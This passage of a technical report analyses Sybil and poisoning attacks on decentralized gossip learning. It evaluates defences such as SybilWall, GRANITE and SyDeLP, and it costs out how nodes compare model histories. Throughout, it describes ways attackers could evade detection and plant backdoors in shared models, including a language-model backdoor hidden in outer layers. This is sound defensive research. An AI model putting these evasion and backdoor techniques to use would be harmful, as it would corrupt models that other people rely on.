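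### When relaying makes up for missing links

Researchers have proved how much a few hops can help in a simpler problem, resilient consensus. Each node holds a single number, and the honest nodes have to agree on a value within the range of their starting numbers, even though up to $f$ nodes send false ones. In the usual method, a node looks at its neighbours' numbers, discards up to $f$ of the highest above its own and up to $f$ of the lowest below its own, and averages the rest. This works only in fairly dense networks. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, let nodes relay numbers over up to $l$ hops and proved which networks then suffice.

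The drawback of relaying is that a malicious node can falsify every number that passes through it. In one example, node 1 holds the number 2 and has three neighbours. Two of them honestly send 4 and 10, and the third, node 3, falsely sends 100. A fifth node, two hops away, sends 8 to node 1 through all three neighbours, but node 3 changes its copy to 100, so node 1 receives 100 twice.

Node 1 looks for the smallest group of nodes that could have produced all the highest numbers. Node 3 alone could have produced both 100s, so with $f = 1$ node 1 discards both. Discarding only the highest number would leave one false 100 in the average. Discarding the 10 as well would mean assuming a second malicious node, so node 1 keeps it. It then averages 2, 4, 8, 8 and 10 to get 6.4.

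Agreement depends on how well honest information can get into any part of the network. The test for this uses two separate groups of nodes and a set of up to $f$ suspects. A node qualifies if information from outside its group can reach it by at least $f+1$ paths of at most $l$ hops. These paths must start at different nodes, meet only at their destination and not use a suspect as a relay. The network passes if every node in one group qualifies, or if at least $f+1$ nodes in the two groups together do. Yuan and Ishii proved that agreement is certain if the network passes for every choice of groups and suspects, and that otherwise some attack can prevent it. The proof covers synchronous networks in which each node sends the same messages to all its neighbours.

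A ring of more than three nodes cannot withstand even one malicious node if each node hears only from its neighbours. In *Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks*, Yuan and Ishii (2025) showed that a ring of eight can withstand one if messages are relayed over four hops, but not three. They also tested a network of 12 nodes, three of them malicious, in which each node had six neighbours. The honest nodes failed to reach agreement with one-hop communication but succeeded with two hops.

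Every node needs at least $2f$ neighbours, whatever the hop limit, so more hops cannot make up for too few neighbours. If malicious nodes can send different information to different neighbours, the minimum rises to $2f+1$, and a ring fails with any number of hops because each node has only two neighbours. SybilWall assumes that malicious nodes send the same information to all their neighbours. In ARGUS, nodes could detect inconsistencies with little overhead by including a short digital fingerprint of the suspect's model when they consult each other.

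Yuan and Ishii simulated a grid of 100 wireless sensors, varying the sensors' range and the number of malicious nodes (from 0 to 11). Allowing a second hop clearly increased the chance of agreement, especially when the range was short and no more than six nodes were malicious, but a third hop added little.

These results do not apply directly to Sybil attacks, because the proofs fix $f$ in advance, whereas a Sybil attacker chooses how many identities to create. The relayed numbers also enter the average, unlike SybilWall's histories. *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2021) describes a scheme closer to ARGUS, in which nodes report on their neighbours so that others can detect misbehaviour. This scheme also requires fewer connections between nodes than conventional methods do.

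### What malicious relays can do

In the consensus work, a malicious relay can change the numbers it passes on or stay silent, but it cannot easily lie about the route. Each message lists the nodes it has passed through. If a neighbour sends a message without listing itself, the receiver detects the error and does not forward the message. Several malicious nodes in a row can leave the earlier ones off the list, but the last must include itself. Yuan and Ishii point out that duplicate messages, unknown routes and missing messages also indicate a faulty node on the route, although ordinary packet loss can also make messages go missing.

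SybilWall's signatures prevent a relay from altering the histories it forwards. Without them, a malicious relay could edit two honest nodes' histories to look alike, making the similarity between Sybils less conspicuous. A relay can still withhold a history, but this does little damage when the relays are Sybils, because the attacker adds its nodes without cutting any links between honest ones. Resending an old history has no effect on a node that already holds a newer version.

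The distance counter is less secure because the producer's signature covers the history and the round but not the distance, which changes at every hop. A malicious relay can understate the distance to make honest nodes forward an entry more often, or overstate it to make them neglect the entry. Under a hard cap, overstating the distance would remove the history. A signed list of relays, like the one in the consensus work, would make false distances easier to detect.

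A relay can also invent histories and sign them with new keys. Suppose a Sybil sends an honest neighbour one invented history every round, each from a different made-up identity and with a claimed distance of two hops. After 100 rounds on the grid, the invented histories would make up about two thirds of that node's draws. The average wait for a genuine direct neighbour's history would rise from 23 rounds to 68.

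Copying honest nodes appears to be a more serious threat. The attacker can take an honest node's published history, sign it with a new key and have a Sybil forward it. The original and the copy then have a similarity close to 1, so the honest node looks like a Sybil and loses its weight. This doesn't reduce the attacker's influence, because the invented identity is nobody's neighbour and has no weight in the average. If a node has three honest neighbours and one Sybil, and the attacker copies all three honest histories, the Sybil becomes the most distinctive neighbour and its share of the average rises from a fifth to a half. SybilWall has no rule for telling an original from a copy, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse did not test this attack.

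A Sybil may also be able to disguise its own history. Neighbours obtain its model by subtracting successive histories, so a constant added to every history cancels out. A Sybil that claims to have been offline at the start could therefore start its sum with random numbers. Its neighbours would still recover the poisoned model, but its history would no longer resemble those of the other Sybils. Nodes could counter this by comparing how each history changed between two rounds instead of the full sums. This would require forwarding two histories from each distant node instead of one.

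ARGUS has to deal with false testimony instead. A malicious witness can try to protect another attacker by reporting nothing suspicious, but this fails if $\kappa$ honest witnesses confirm the trigger. It can also try to frame an honest node by confirming a false alarm. To prevent this, Biswas and colleagues advise setting $\kappa$ above the expected number of attackers, but a high $\kappa$ also makes real attackers harder to catch. When they required three confirmations in a fully connected network of eight nodes, four of them malicious, honest nodes rejected only 16.4% of malicious models, and the backdoor worked on 26% of marked pictures. With Sybils, the defender has no fixed number of attackers to plan for, because the attacker can add witnesses for as long as the suspect has room for more neighbours.

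## Limits on connections and the cost of an identity

SybilWall detects Sybils by their similarity to one another, so an attacker with a single well-connected identity could defeat it. Without a limit on connections, one fake identity could link to all 99 honest nodes in the default test network and send each a poisoned model every round. Forwarding would not help, because there would be no second Sybil's history to forward. Werthenbach and Pouwelse rule out this attack by assuming a maximum number of connections per node, which is eight in their experiments.

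### How a cap multiplies the Sybils

Under the cap, each identity can reach at most eight honest nodes. To place an average of φ attack edges on each of $n$ honest nodes with a cap of $d$ connections, the attacker needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{n\varphi}{d} \right\rceil$$

With 99 honest nodes and a cap of eight connections per node, the default attack uses 13 Sybils at a density of 1, and an attack at a density of 4 uses 50. A cap of four would raise the first figure to 25. Because a wide attack uses more Sybils, it puts more near-identical histories into circulation, and honest nodes are more likely to receive two of them.

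The cap on connections does not limit the number of identities, and it adds little work for the attacker. SybilWall assumes that all Sybils send the same model, so going from one Sybil to 13 takes 12 more keys and no extra training. The attacker also sends the same number of messages, because the number of attack edges does not change.

The cap also applies to honest nodes, which limits how many Sybils can attach to each of them. If a node has eight places and one honest neighbour, Sybils can take at most seven places. Under plain averaging, those seven would supply 7/9 of the node's average. If they all send the same model, SybilWall cuts their weights to zero, and the node averages its own model with its honest neighbour's. This keeps the poison out, but the node now learns from only one other node.

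### Surrounding a node with Sybils

In an eclipse attack, Sybils take the eighth place as well, so the node receives models only from the attacker. SybilWall cannot defend against this because it measures each neighbour against the most distinctive one, which is now also a Sybil, and the forwarded histories that might expose the attack would also have to come through Sybils. Werthenbach and Pouwelse leave eclipse attacks out of scope. They suggest that an invitation-only network with accountability might guarantee every node an honest neighbour, but they wanted to spare users this kind of hurdle.

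A cap can even help an attacker surround a node, because once Sybils have filled all eight places, the node must refuse every honest node that tries to connect.

Choosing neighbours at random helps only while Sybils are a limited share of the candidates. If half of the candidates are Sybils, a node that picks eight at random gets eight Sybils 0.4% of the time. If nine in ten are Sybils, this happens 43% of the time. With four neighbours, the figures are 6% and 66%. An attacker that can create identities for free can make its share as large as it wants.

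### Enforcing the cap

A node can easily limit its own connections by refusing new neighbours once it has, say, eight. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008), an early Sybil defence based on social networks, has honest nodes limit themselves this way, for example to 30 links. The limit is meant to stop an attacker from gaining many attack edges at once by taking over a very well-connected honest node.

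Limiting another node's connections is harder, because a node sees only its own links. A Sybil with 99 neighbours can report to each of them that it has eight. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that slow internet connections may naturally limit how many neighbours a node has, and that random walks or latency measurements could expose nodes with too many links. They tested none of these ideas, and their experiments used fixed networks from which they had removed surplus links before training began.

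A random walk follows a randomly chosen link at each step, and in the long run it visits each node in proportion to the node's degree. Suppose that 99 honest nodes have eight honest neighbours each and that one Sybil is linked to all of them. The Sybil would receive 10% of the visits and each honest node 0.9%, which would make the Sybil stand out. But when the walk reaches a Sybil, the attacker decides where it goes next. Counting visits also detects only identities with too many links, so an operator that runs 13 identities with eight links each would go undetected.

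Latency measurements can link different identities to one machine. *Web3 Sybil avoidance using network latency* (Stokkink, Ileri and colleagues, 2023) describes SybilSys, in which a node measures how long each candidate takes to reply and accepts it only if that time differs enough from those of all the neighbours it has already accepted. An attacker can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than the physical route allows.

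A basic version of the defence was tested on Tribler, a peer-to-peer video network with roughly 50,000 nodes, against one machine running 100 Sybils. Although 99% of the identities in the measuring node's initial sample were Sybils, the node still found honest neighbours within the five-minute test. It took longer than it did without Sybils.

The Sybils in this test did not delay their replies. If each had waited a different amount of time, they could have passed for separate machines. Stokkink and colleagues therefore added a second check, in which a node sends a burst of 20 messages to each of two identities. Replies from two different machines travel separately at first and then join in a queue, which produces a sudden jump in the measured times. Replies from a single machine share the route from the start and show no such jump.

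SybilSys has two limitations that matter for gossip learning. It does not cover attackers with many machines, such as a network of hijacked computers. It also assumes that honest nodes are geographically dispersed, so it could mistake honest nodes at the same location for one machine.

SybilSys is also poorly suited to the spread attack on SybilWall. Each node compares the latencies of its own neighbours, so SybilSys can stop one machine from placing two Sybils next to the same node. At an attack edge density of 1, however, no honest node has two Sybil neighbours to compare. Nodes could pool their measurements, but the same machine shows different latencies when measured from different places. The latency check would therefore work mainly against dense attacks, in which SybilWall can already compare Sybils without forwarding.

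### Defences that rely on trust between people

The idea of limiting harm by the number of attack edges comes from older Sybil defences for social networks. In SybilGuard, a link means that two people know each other and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. A malicious user can create many identities, but has to fool real people one at a time to link them to honest users. The fake identities therefore form a large group with only a few links to everyone else.

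SybilGuard uses this bottleneck by sending routes through the network. Each node has a fixed rule that assigns an outgoing link to every incoming link, so two routes that cross the same link in the same direction follow the same path from then on. Node A accepts an unknown node B if enough of A's routes cross B's routes.

A Sybil's route must cross an attack edge to reach an honest node's route. All routes that cross the same attack edge then follow the same path, differing only in how many steps they have left. If routes are $w$ steps long, honest nodes accept at most about $w$ Sybils per attack edge, however many the attacker creates. In a simulated network of a million nodes, $w$ was roughly 2,000.

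In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues reduced the number of accepted Sybils to about ten per attack edge. An attacker would then need nearly 100,000 attack edges to make accepted Sybils outnumber a million honest nodes, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. The method assumes that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", meaning that a short random walk can end up almost anywhere in it. Yu and colleagues tested this assumption on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science publications, and found that 10 to 20 steps were enough.

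These guarantees do not apply in SybilWall's setting, which has far too many attack edges. In the million-node network, SybilGuard's bound holds up to about 15,000 attack edges and SybilLimit's up to about 100,000, or 0.015 and 0.1 per honest node. SybilWall's default attack has 1 per honest node. An attacker on a social network has to form a relationship with a person to create an attack edge, but in an open gossip network the attacker only has to make a connection request.

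Even on social networks, trust links can be less scarce than the theory requires. On the Chinese network RenRen, for example, many Sybils were isolated from one another and each linked to many honest users, rather than clustered behind a few attack edges.

*Trust-Based Collection of Information in Distributed Reputation Networks* (Gkorou, Pouwelse and Epema, 2015) presents EscapeLimit, a method that aims to work without a social network. It treats past dealings, such as the amount of data one user has sent another, as evidence of trust. A node collects information through random walks that return to it frequently and have an expected length of three or four hops. The paper measures success by the escape probability, the share of walks that end up among the Sybils. This probability depends on the number of attack edges per honest node rather than on the number of Sybils.

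In emulations with 1,000 honest nodes and 100 Sybils, walks that favoured links with a history of heavy use escaped much less often than walks that chose links evenly. This held with up to four attack edges per honest node, well into SybilWall's dense range. But the setup gave most attack edges a low weight, on the grounds that a long record of dealings is hard to fake. In synchronous gossip learning, each neighbour sends the same amount of data every round, so a Sybil that participates normally builds as strong a record as an honest node.

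### The price of having few neighbours

A lower cap forces the attacker to use more Sybils, but it also slows learning because updates take longer to spread between nodes. The second-largest eigenvalue of the mixing matrix gives a rough estimate of this slowdown. It is the fraction of the most persistent difference between nodes' models that remains after a round of averaging. The table shows how long averaging alone would take to halve that difference among 99 nodes with equal weights, based on this eigenvalue.

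| Network | Neighbours per node | Rounds to halve the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | about 516 |
| Ring with links to the four nearest nodes on each side | 8 | about 51 |
| Random links | 4 | about 6 |
| Random links | 8 | about 2 |

In a randomly linked network, halving the connection cap from eight to four nearly doubles the minimum number of Sybils but makes averaging about three times slower. Link placement affects speed even more. With eight neighbours each, nodes that link only to nearby nodes average about 25 times more slowly than nodes that link at random. These figures are not training times, because learning also depends on training, which creates new differences between nodes every round. One benefit of slow averaging is that poison also spreads more slowly.

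Changing neighbours regularly can make up for having only a few at once. Belal and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a changing network reaches agreement at a rate independent of its size, and one honest neighbour at a time can be enough.

### Few neighbours at once, many over time

Changing neighbours regularly weakens the cap, because the cap limits only simultaneous connections. A Sybil with eight links that switches all its neighbours every round can reach 99 honest nodes in 13 rounds. Honest nodes are also less likely to avoid malicious neighbours. If 10% of the network is malicious and each node has four random neighbours, about 66% of honest nodes have no malicious neighbour in a fixed network. If nodes draw new neighbours every round, only 1.5% of honest nodes will have avoided malicious neighbours after ten rounds.

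Meeting several Sybils over time could help SybilWall, since a node keeps the histories it receives and can compare an old neighbour's history with a new one's. But a node needs two successive histories from a neighbour to recover that neighbour's model. If all its neighbours changed every round, the node would usually have only one history from each and could not use their models. Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall only on fixed networks, which no node joined or left during training.

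The service that supplies new neighbours is also open to attack. In random peer sampling, nodes regularly swap parts of their address lists, which normally gives each node a nearly random selection. Malicious nodes can flood this exchange with their own addresses to take up too many places among honest nodes' neighbours (a hub attack) or surround individual nodes completely.

Existing samplers that resist this flooding, such as BASALT, control the malicious share of a node's neighbours only on average. This is not enough for rules that discard a fixed number of suspicious models. With ten neighbours and 30% malicious nodes, a node has three malicious neighbours on average, but in about 15% of random draws it has five or more.

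GRANITE, the framework by Belal and colleagues, limits the effect of flooding. Each node keeps a growing set of all the addresses it has ever seen and picks its neighbours from that set using a hash-based ranking that other nodes cannot influence. Sending an address a thousand times adds it to the set only once, so flooding gives the attacker only a temporary advantage. Suppose a network has 300 malicious and 700 honest nodes. If a node has heard of all 300 malicious nodes but only 100 honest ones, its set is 75% malicious. As the remaining honest addresses arrive, this share falls to 30%. Belal and colleagues show that the malicious share declines exponentially after a warm-up period.

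In the second step, each node uses its current estimate of the malicious share to decide how many models to treat as suspect. It adds a safety margin from the Chernoff bound, which limits how far a random draw is likely to stray from its average. The node compares its neighbours' models with its own and either discards the most distant ones or limits how far they can pull the average. As the estimate falls, the node filters less and learns faster.

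With this combination, training converged with up to 30% of nodes malicious, on networks with as few as one-ninth of the links that the theory behind the filtering rules requires. The tests included two strong poisoning attacks and different levels of flooding.

GRANITE does not cover Sybil attacks, though, and its main argument assumes that the number of malicious addresses is fixed and that each node knows or overestimates it. If the attacker in the example added 6,000 identities, the malicious share would approach 90% instead of 30%. A node with eight neighbours would then have only malicious neighbours in 43% of draws.

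Targeted poisoning is also outside GRANITE's scope. Belal and colleagues accept a spike in the attacker's influence during the warm-up because training can recover from attacks that only stop the model from learning. A backdoor planted during that period could persist long after the malicious share had fallen.

### Making identities expensive

If honest nodes cannot recognise fake identities, a defence can instead require computational work from every identity. Mosqueda González and colleagues propose SyDeLP, in which a participant must do a certain amount of computation in every round before its model counts. Participants send their models to a group of verifiers, which filter and average them into one global model and record the results on a blockchain, so SyDeLP is not a gossip method. Its computation requirement is still relevant because SybilWall does not limit the number of identities.

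The computation is a verifiable delay function, a calculation that takes a set number of consecutive steps but is quick for others to check. The input includes the participant's public key and the latest block, so an attacker cannot reuse one result for several Sybils or prepare results in advance. Extra processors do not speed up a single calculation, but an attacker can still run calculations for different Sybils on different processors.

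The required work falls with good behaviour. After each round, the verifiers run a robust rule such as Multi-Krum. Participants whose models it selects gain a point, and the others lose one, down to a minimum of zero. If the initial difficulty is $D$, a participant with $\Phi$ points has to do

$$D\left(\frac{T-\alpha}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi}$$

steps, where $T$ is the number of rounds and $\alpha$ sets the size of the discount.

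Reducing the computing power required of well-behaved participants also helps a patient attacker. It can start with as many Sybils as its computing power supports, have them send honest models, and use the computing power this frees to add more Sybils. Mosqueda González and colleagues derived the formula from this attack. An attacker that can support $P$ identities at the full requirement can have at most $\alpha P$ by the end, so the system is safe as long as the robust rule withstands that many. The table shows the trade-off for 100 rounds and a rule that withstands 40 malicious participants.

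| α | Final difficulty for an honest node | Its total work, relative to no discount | Full-price identities the attacker may afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| 2 | 37% | 63% | 20 |
| 5 | 2% | 24% | 8 |

With α = 5, an honest node saves about three quarters of the work, but the system is safe only against an attacker with a fifth of the computing power.

These savings depend on the rule always selecting the honest node's model. Multi-Krum can reject honest nodes when data are non-i.i.d., and those nodes would still have to do the calculation at or near full difficulty. Every honest node must also be able to train and complete the calculation at full difficulty within the time limit, so the slowest device limits how difficult the calculation can be. For a phone, that could be a lot of work on top of training. Mosqueda González and colleagues did not measure the burden on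 honest nodes.

The attacker also does not have to do more computation than the honest nodes combined. If 67 honest participants each perform one calculation per round, they perform 67 in total, while the attacker needs only 41 to exceed a limit of 40.

In the experiment, 100 nodes, 33 of them malicious, trained a spam filter for text messages. The attackers flipped labels, reversed the direction of their updates or sent random numbers, using either uniform Sybils, which send identical models, or diverse ones. SyDeLP kept performance close to its level without an attack in more cases than SybilWall or MAB-RFL, another defence aimed at similar-looking Sybils. None of the three stopped label flipping by diverse Sybils, which reduced the F1 score (a measure of how well the filter finds spam without false alarms) to almost zero.

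This result provides little evidence about how hard identities are to obtain. The experiments fixed the number of malicious nodes at 33, below the 40 that Multi-Krum was set to withstand, so the result depended on Multi-Krum rather than on the computation. They also used an implementation without the blockchain and did not test the patient attacker.

Mosqueda González and colleagues also criticise earlier defences, including SybilWall, for assuming a network with controlled admission. This is only partly fair, since SybilWall allows unlimited Sybils and needs outside help only to guarantee an honest neighbour. In addition, two of the three attacks in their comparison aim to ruin the model, whereas SybilWall is meant to stop attacks that plant a particular error. A stronger objection is that submitting a poisoned model takes an attacker very little effort, while honest nodes have to work to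 check it. SyDeLP verifiers can discard a submission that lacks valid work before examining the model.

A network can also require identities to earn influence through time and good conduct. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives every participant a reputation between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. After each training round, at least three evaluators test whether the participant's update improves accuracy on a public set of examples, and the majority verdict raises or lowers its reputation. New identities must wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate averaging or take part in the most important votes. When 300 Sybils attacked a 1,000-node test network, model validation was 84.2% correct if votes depended on reputation, 62.8% if they depended on computing work, and 47.6% if they depended on a financial stake.

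However, the waiting period does not apply to training. An update's weight in the average is proportional to the sender's reputation, so two newcomers together count for at least as much as one established participant with the same amount of data. Reputation also falls slowly, because each round reduces the weight of older verdicts by only 5%. A Sybil with a long perfect record would keep more than half its weight after 13 consecutive bad verdicts. A backdoor might not lead to any bad verdicts, because the evaluators test only ordinary examples.

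## How many models each node must compare

SybilWall compares model histories in pairs, so doubling the number of histories a node holds roughly quadruples the number of comparisons it must make. The number of histories depends on how many neighbours each node has and how far histories travel.

### Counting histories and pairs

Suppose every node has $D$ neighbours. A node then receives $D$ histories from one hop away. Each of its neighbours has $D-1$ other neighbours, so up to $D(D-1)$ more histories come from two hops away, and each further hop multiplies the number of new ones by $D-1$. The largest possible number within $h$ hops is

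$$N_h = D + D(D-1) + \dots + D(D-1)^{h-1}$$

and $n$ histories form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

| Hops | Histories, 4 neighbours | Pairs, 4 neighbours | Histories, 8 neighbours | Pairs, 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 28 |
| 2 | 16 | 120 | 64 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 52 | 1,326 | 456 | 103,740 |

At three hops, halving the number of neighbours cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 78.

Real networks usually have fewer nodes within reach than the formula gives, because it assumes that every link leads to a new node. Two neighbours of a node are often neighbours of each other, or share a neighbour further out. On a large grid where every node links to the eight around it, which SybilWall's test networks resemble, there are 24 nodes within two hops and 48 within three. The size of the network also sets a limit. With 99 honest nodes and 13 Sybils, a node can hold at most 111 histories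 other than its own, which make 6,105 pairs.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse describe SybilWall as having "boundless scalability", but this holds only if nodes discard histories. Without a fixed limit on distance, each node's database keeps growing in a large network. A node with eight neighbours can receive eight forwarded histories per round, so after 300 rounds it could hold about 2,400, which form about 2.9 million pairs.

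### The cost of the calculation

Werthenbach and Pouwelse measured the similarity calculation at a server for LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and found that its running time rose with the square of the number of nodes. The test also used up all the memory they had allocated. The delay is minor at a smaller scale. Fung and colleagues ran FoolsGold with 10 to 50 clients, and it took less than 1.5 seconds even with 50.

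Comparing histories takes a gossip node little computation relative to training. LeNet-5 has about 62,000 parameters, so comparing two histories takes roughly 124,000 arithmetic operations. In SybilWall's default setting, a node's share of the CIFAR-10 photographs is about 500 images, and ten passes over them take roughly 20 billion operations. Comparing 64 histories with one another would add about 1% to that, and comparing 111 would add 4%, but comparing 456 would add about two thirds.

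A node can also reuse most of its earlier results, because the similarity of two histories stays the same until one of them changes. At a FoolsGold server every history changes in every round, but at a SybilWall node with eight neighbours at most 16 do (the neighbours' own histories and the eight that they forward). A node with 456 histories therefore needs to recalculate the similarity of at most 7,160 of the 103,740 pairs per round.

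### What an extra hop buys

A small example illustrates what a node gains by comparing more models. The 100 honest nodes form a ten-by-ten grid whose opposite edges are joined, so each has four honest neighbours. Each Sybil has one attack edge. We assume that an honest node with a Sybil neighbour always catches that Sybil if a second Sybil's history reaches the node within the hop limit. The results are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

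As with any hard cap of $R$ hops, two Sybils stay undetected only if the honest nodes they attack are at least $R$ hops apart, because a Sybil's history uses one hop to reach the honest node it attacks.

With a limit of one hop, any two nodes are far enough apart, so the attacker can attack all 100. With a limit of two, it cannot attack two adjacent nodes. It can still attack 50, arranged like the white squares of a chessboard. This is the maximum, because the grid divides into 50 pairs of adjacent nodes and the attacker can attack only one node in each pair.

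With a limit of three, attacked nodes must be at least three hops apart. Each attacked node and its four neighbours then form a group of five that doesn't overlap any other group, so at most 20 nodes can be attacked. Placing the attacked nodes a knight's move apart reaches this maximum. A similar argument gives a maximum of 12 for four hops.

| Hop limit | Most attack edges undetected | Honest models compared | Pairs |
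|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 50 | 12 | 66 |
| 3 | 20 | 24 | 276 |
| 4 | at most 12 | 40 | 780 |

The second hop adds 60 pairs to compare and removes 50 attack edges. The third adds 210 pairs and removes 30 edges, and the fourth adds 504 pairs and may remove as few as eight edges. The example favours the defence because it assumes that histories arrive without delay, every match leads to detection, and the attacker never uses one Sybil for several attack edges.

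Nodes between two attacked nodes could improve on these figures. With a limit of two hops, a node in the middle receives both Sybils' histories but cannot act on them itself. If it sent each matching history to the honest node next to the other Sybil, the attacker would have to keep its attack edges three hops apart, and a two-hop limit would work as well as a three-hop one. The honest nodes would not need to trust the node in the middle, because they could check the signatures and compare the histories themselves.

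### Memory and traffic

For larger models, storing and sending histories is a bigger problem than comparing them. The table assumes eight neighbours and four bytes per parameter. DistilBERT, which Pan and Tang used in their 2026 tests, is a compact language model with 67 million parameters.

| | LeNet-5 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| One history | 0.25 MB | 268 MB |
| All histories within 1 hop | 2 MB | 2.1 GB |
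| All histories within 2 hops | 16 MB | 17 GB |
| All histories within 3 hops | 113 MB | 122 GB |
| Sent per round, plain gossip learning | 2 MB | 2.1 GB |
| Sent per round, SybilWall | 4 MB | 4.3 GB |

A phone could hold three hops' worth of LeNet-5 histories, but two hops' worth of DistilBERT histories take more memory than most phones have. One history of the 8.6-billion-parameter language model from the *Agora* run would take 34 GB, and 64 would take 2.2 TB.

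The forwarded history in each SybilWall message doubles the traffic compared with plain gossip learning. On a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, a round takes under two seconds for LeNet-5 and 29 minutes for DistilBERT.

Storing numbers at half precision would normally halve these figures, but it doesn't work for neighbours' histories. A node recovers a neighbour's model by subtracting one running sum from the next. After 1,000 rounds the sum is about 1,000 times as large as the model, and a two-byte number has only about three significant digits, so the rounding error would swamp the difference. Forwarded histories could use half precision, since nodes only compare them, but the producer would have to sign the rounded version as well.

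### Waiting for evidence

Forwarding one history per neighbour keeps traffic the same however far histories travel. If nodes instead forwarded every history from within two hops in every round, each message would contain eight histories, the sender's own and seven others. With three hops, each message would contain 57. Uploading a round of DistilBERT histories would take almost two hours for two hops and more than 13 hours for three.

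SybilWall avoids this traffic, but evidence takes longer to arrive. Under a two-hop cap, a given history arrives every seven rounds on average, but the last of the 56 histories from two hops away takes about 30 rounds. A third hop adds much more delay, because two nodes must each draw the same history in turn. In a tree-like network with a three-hop cap and full databases, the first forwarding takes about 29 rounds and the second about 65, so a history from three hops away would take about 94 rounds to arrive, nearly a third of a 300-round run.

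The poison does not wait for this evidence. If each honest node has four honest neighbours and one Sybil, and training removes none of the backdoor, its strength after $t$ rounds of plain averaging is

$$1 - \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^t$$

It passes half strength in the fourth round and reaches 72% in the seventh. In practice, the attacker's own model also needs time to learn the backdoor, which gives honest nodes a few more rounds. But honest training removes some backdoors very slowly, so cutting off the Sybils in round 30 may leave much of the damage in place.

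An out-of-date history is also least useful early on. In round 20, a history that is 13 rounds out of date sums only seven of the 20 models so far, whereas in round 300 it sums 287 of 300. Two Sybils with identical models are therefore harder to match in the first few dozen rounds, while the models are still changing quickly.

A neighbour could avoid part of the delay by forwarding its seven histories in a fixed rotation instead of drawing them at random. All seven would then arrive within seven rounds, with no extra traffic. The average copy would be three rounds old instead of six, not counting travel time.

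### Comparing only direct neighbours with the rest

A node needs weights only for its direct neighbours, so comparing distant histories with one another seems unnecessary. With eight neighbours and 456 histories, comparing each neighbour's history with every other history takes 3,612 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 103,740.

With pardoning, this shortcut can leave out a necessary comparison, because the discount also depends on the distant node's own closest match. If that node is a Sybil, its closest match may be another distant Sybil, and the shortcut never compares those two.

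Suppose an honest neighbour has a similarity of 0.6 to a distant Sybil, which has a similarity of 0.98 to a second distant Sybil, and the most distinctive neighbour has a score of 0.9. With all pairs available, pardoning lowers the 0.6 to 0.37 and the honest neighbour keeps its full weight. Without the comparison between the two Sybils, the 0.6 is not discounted and the honest neighbour's weight drops to 0.28. Before rescaling, the shortcut makes no neighbour look less suspicious than the full method does, but it can penalise honest nodes that the full method would pardon.

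A node can get the exact answer without comparing every pair. It first compares its neighbours' histories with all the others. For each neighbour, it then finds the most similar history from a distant node and compares that history with all the others to calculate the discount. Since pardoning can only lower a similarity, the node can stop once the discounted value is at least as high as the next undiscounted one. If one distant match per neighbour is enough, 456 histories require about 7,200 comparisons in total. The node would also have to rescale against its best-scoring neighbour, because it would not have scores for most distant nodes.

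### Keeping fewer histories

Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest dropping outdated histories, but how well this works depends on how often new copies arrive. Under a two-hop cap with random draws, dropping histories more than 20 rounds old would leave about 5% missing at any time. Without a cap, a tree-like network might refresh a given history only every 98 rounds, so even a 50-round limit would leave about 60% missing.

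A history's age therefore doesn't reliably show whether it matters. A neighbour's score depends on its single closest match, so a node could instead keep the three closest matches for each neighbour. With eight neighbours, that is at most 24 distant histories. A history that resembles none of the neighbours is unlikely to affect their weights, except by changing another history's discount.

Random sampling is simpler. If a node compares a random half of its 64 histories in each round, the number of pairs falls from 2,016 to 496, and any given pair of Sybils has about a one-in-four chance of being in the sample. If the node always includes its neighbours and samples only the distant histories, a given distant Sybil has a one-in-two chance of being included in each round, and the average wait is two rounds. Sampling reduces computation but not memory use, because the node still has to store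 the histories it might sample later.

### Sending shorter histories

A node needs a neighbour's full model for averaging, but only enough of a distant node's history to recognise a match. For deep networks, including one with 128 million parameters, Fung and colleagues compared only the output layer, which turns internal features into scores for each class. They left out the inner layers because those layers' effect on the output is harder to interpret.

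LeNet-5's output layer has 850 parameters, or 3.4 kB. In every round, a node could forward the output layer from each of its seven other neighbours' histories. This would take 24 kB per message, a tenth of the size of one full history. To cover three hops, it would forward 56 output layers, which is still only 190 kB. Evidence from three hops away would then arrive after two forwarding steps instead of 94 rounds. Each producer would have to sign its output layer separately, and its direct neighbours could check that the layer matches the full history before passing it on.

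Comparing less of the model can even improve detection. In one attack by Pan and Tang, malicious nodes put the backdoor in the first and last layers of a language model and make the middle layers look like an honest node's. The middle layers have over 80% of the parameters, so comparing whole models measures mostly the disguised part. But if attackers know that nodes compare only the output layer, they can make that layer differ between Sybils and put more of the backdoor elsewhere. Honest nodes may also look too similar when so few parameters are compared.

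A sketch is a short summary of the whole history. One way to make it is to multiply the history by a table of random numbers that all nodes share, producing $k$ numbers in place of millions. If the true similarity is $c$, the typical error of the similarity between two sketches is about

$$\frac{1-c^2}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For a sketch of 1,000 numbers and a similarity of 0.9, the error is 0.006, which is small enough to tell 0.90 from 0.94. The sketch takes 4 kB regardless of model size. For DistilBERT, 56 sketches would add less than 0.1% to the size of one history.

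An attacker who knows the random table can change the sketch while hardly changing the model. For DistilBERT and a sketch of 1,000 numbers, altering the history by about 0.4% of its length in the right direction would change the sketch beyond recognition. Nodes could prevent this by choosing a new table after everyone has published their histories, but they would need a shared random number that the attacker could neither predict nor influence, which is difficult to arrange without a server.

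### Checking models one at a time

Some defences examine each model separately instead of comparing pairs of models. In ARGUS, the computation needed to search for triggers depends only on the number of neighbours, classes and steps per search, not on the size of the network. In the 200-class test by Biswas and colleagues, a node with three neighbours and three steps per search needed about 1,800 optimisation steps per round. With eight neighbours, it would need 4,800.

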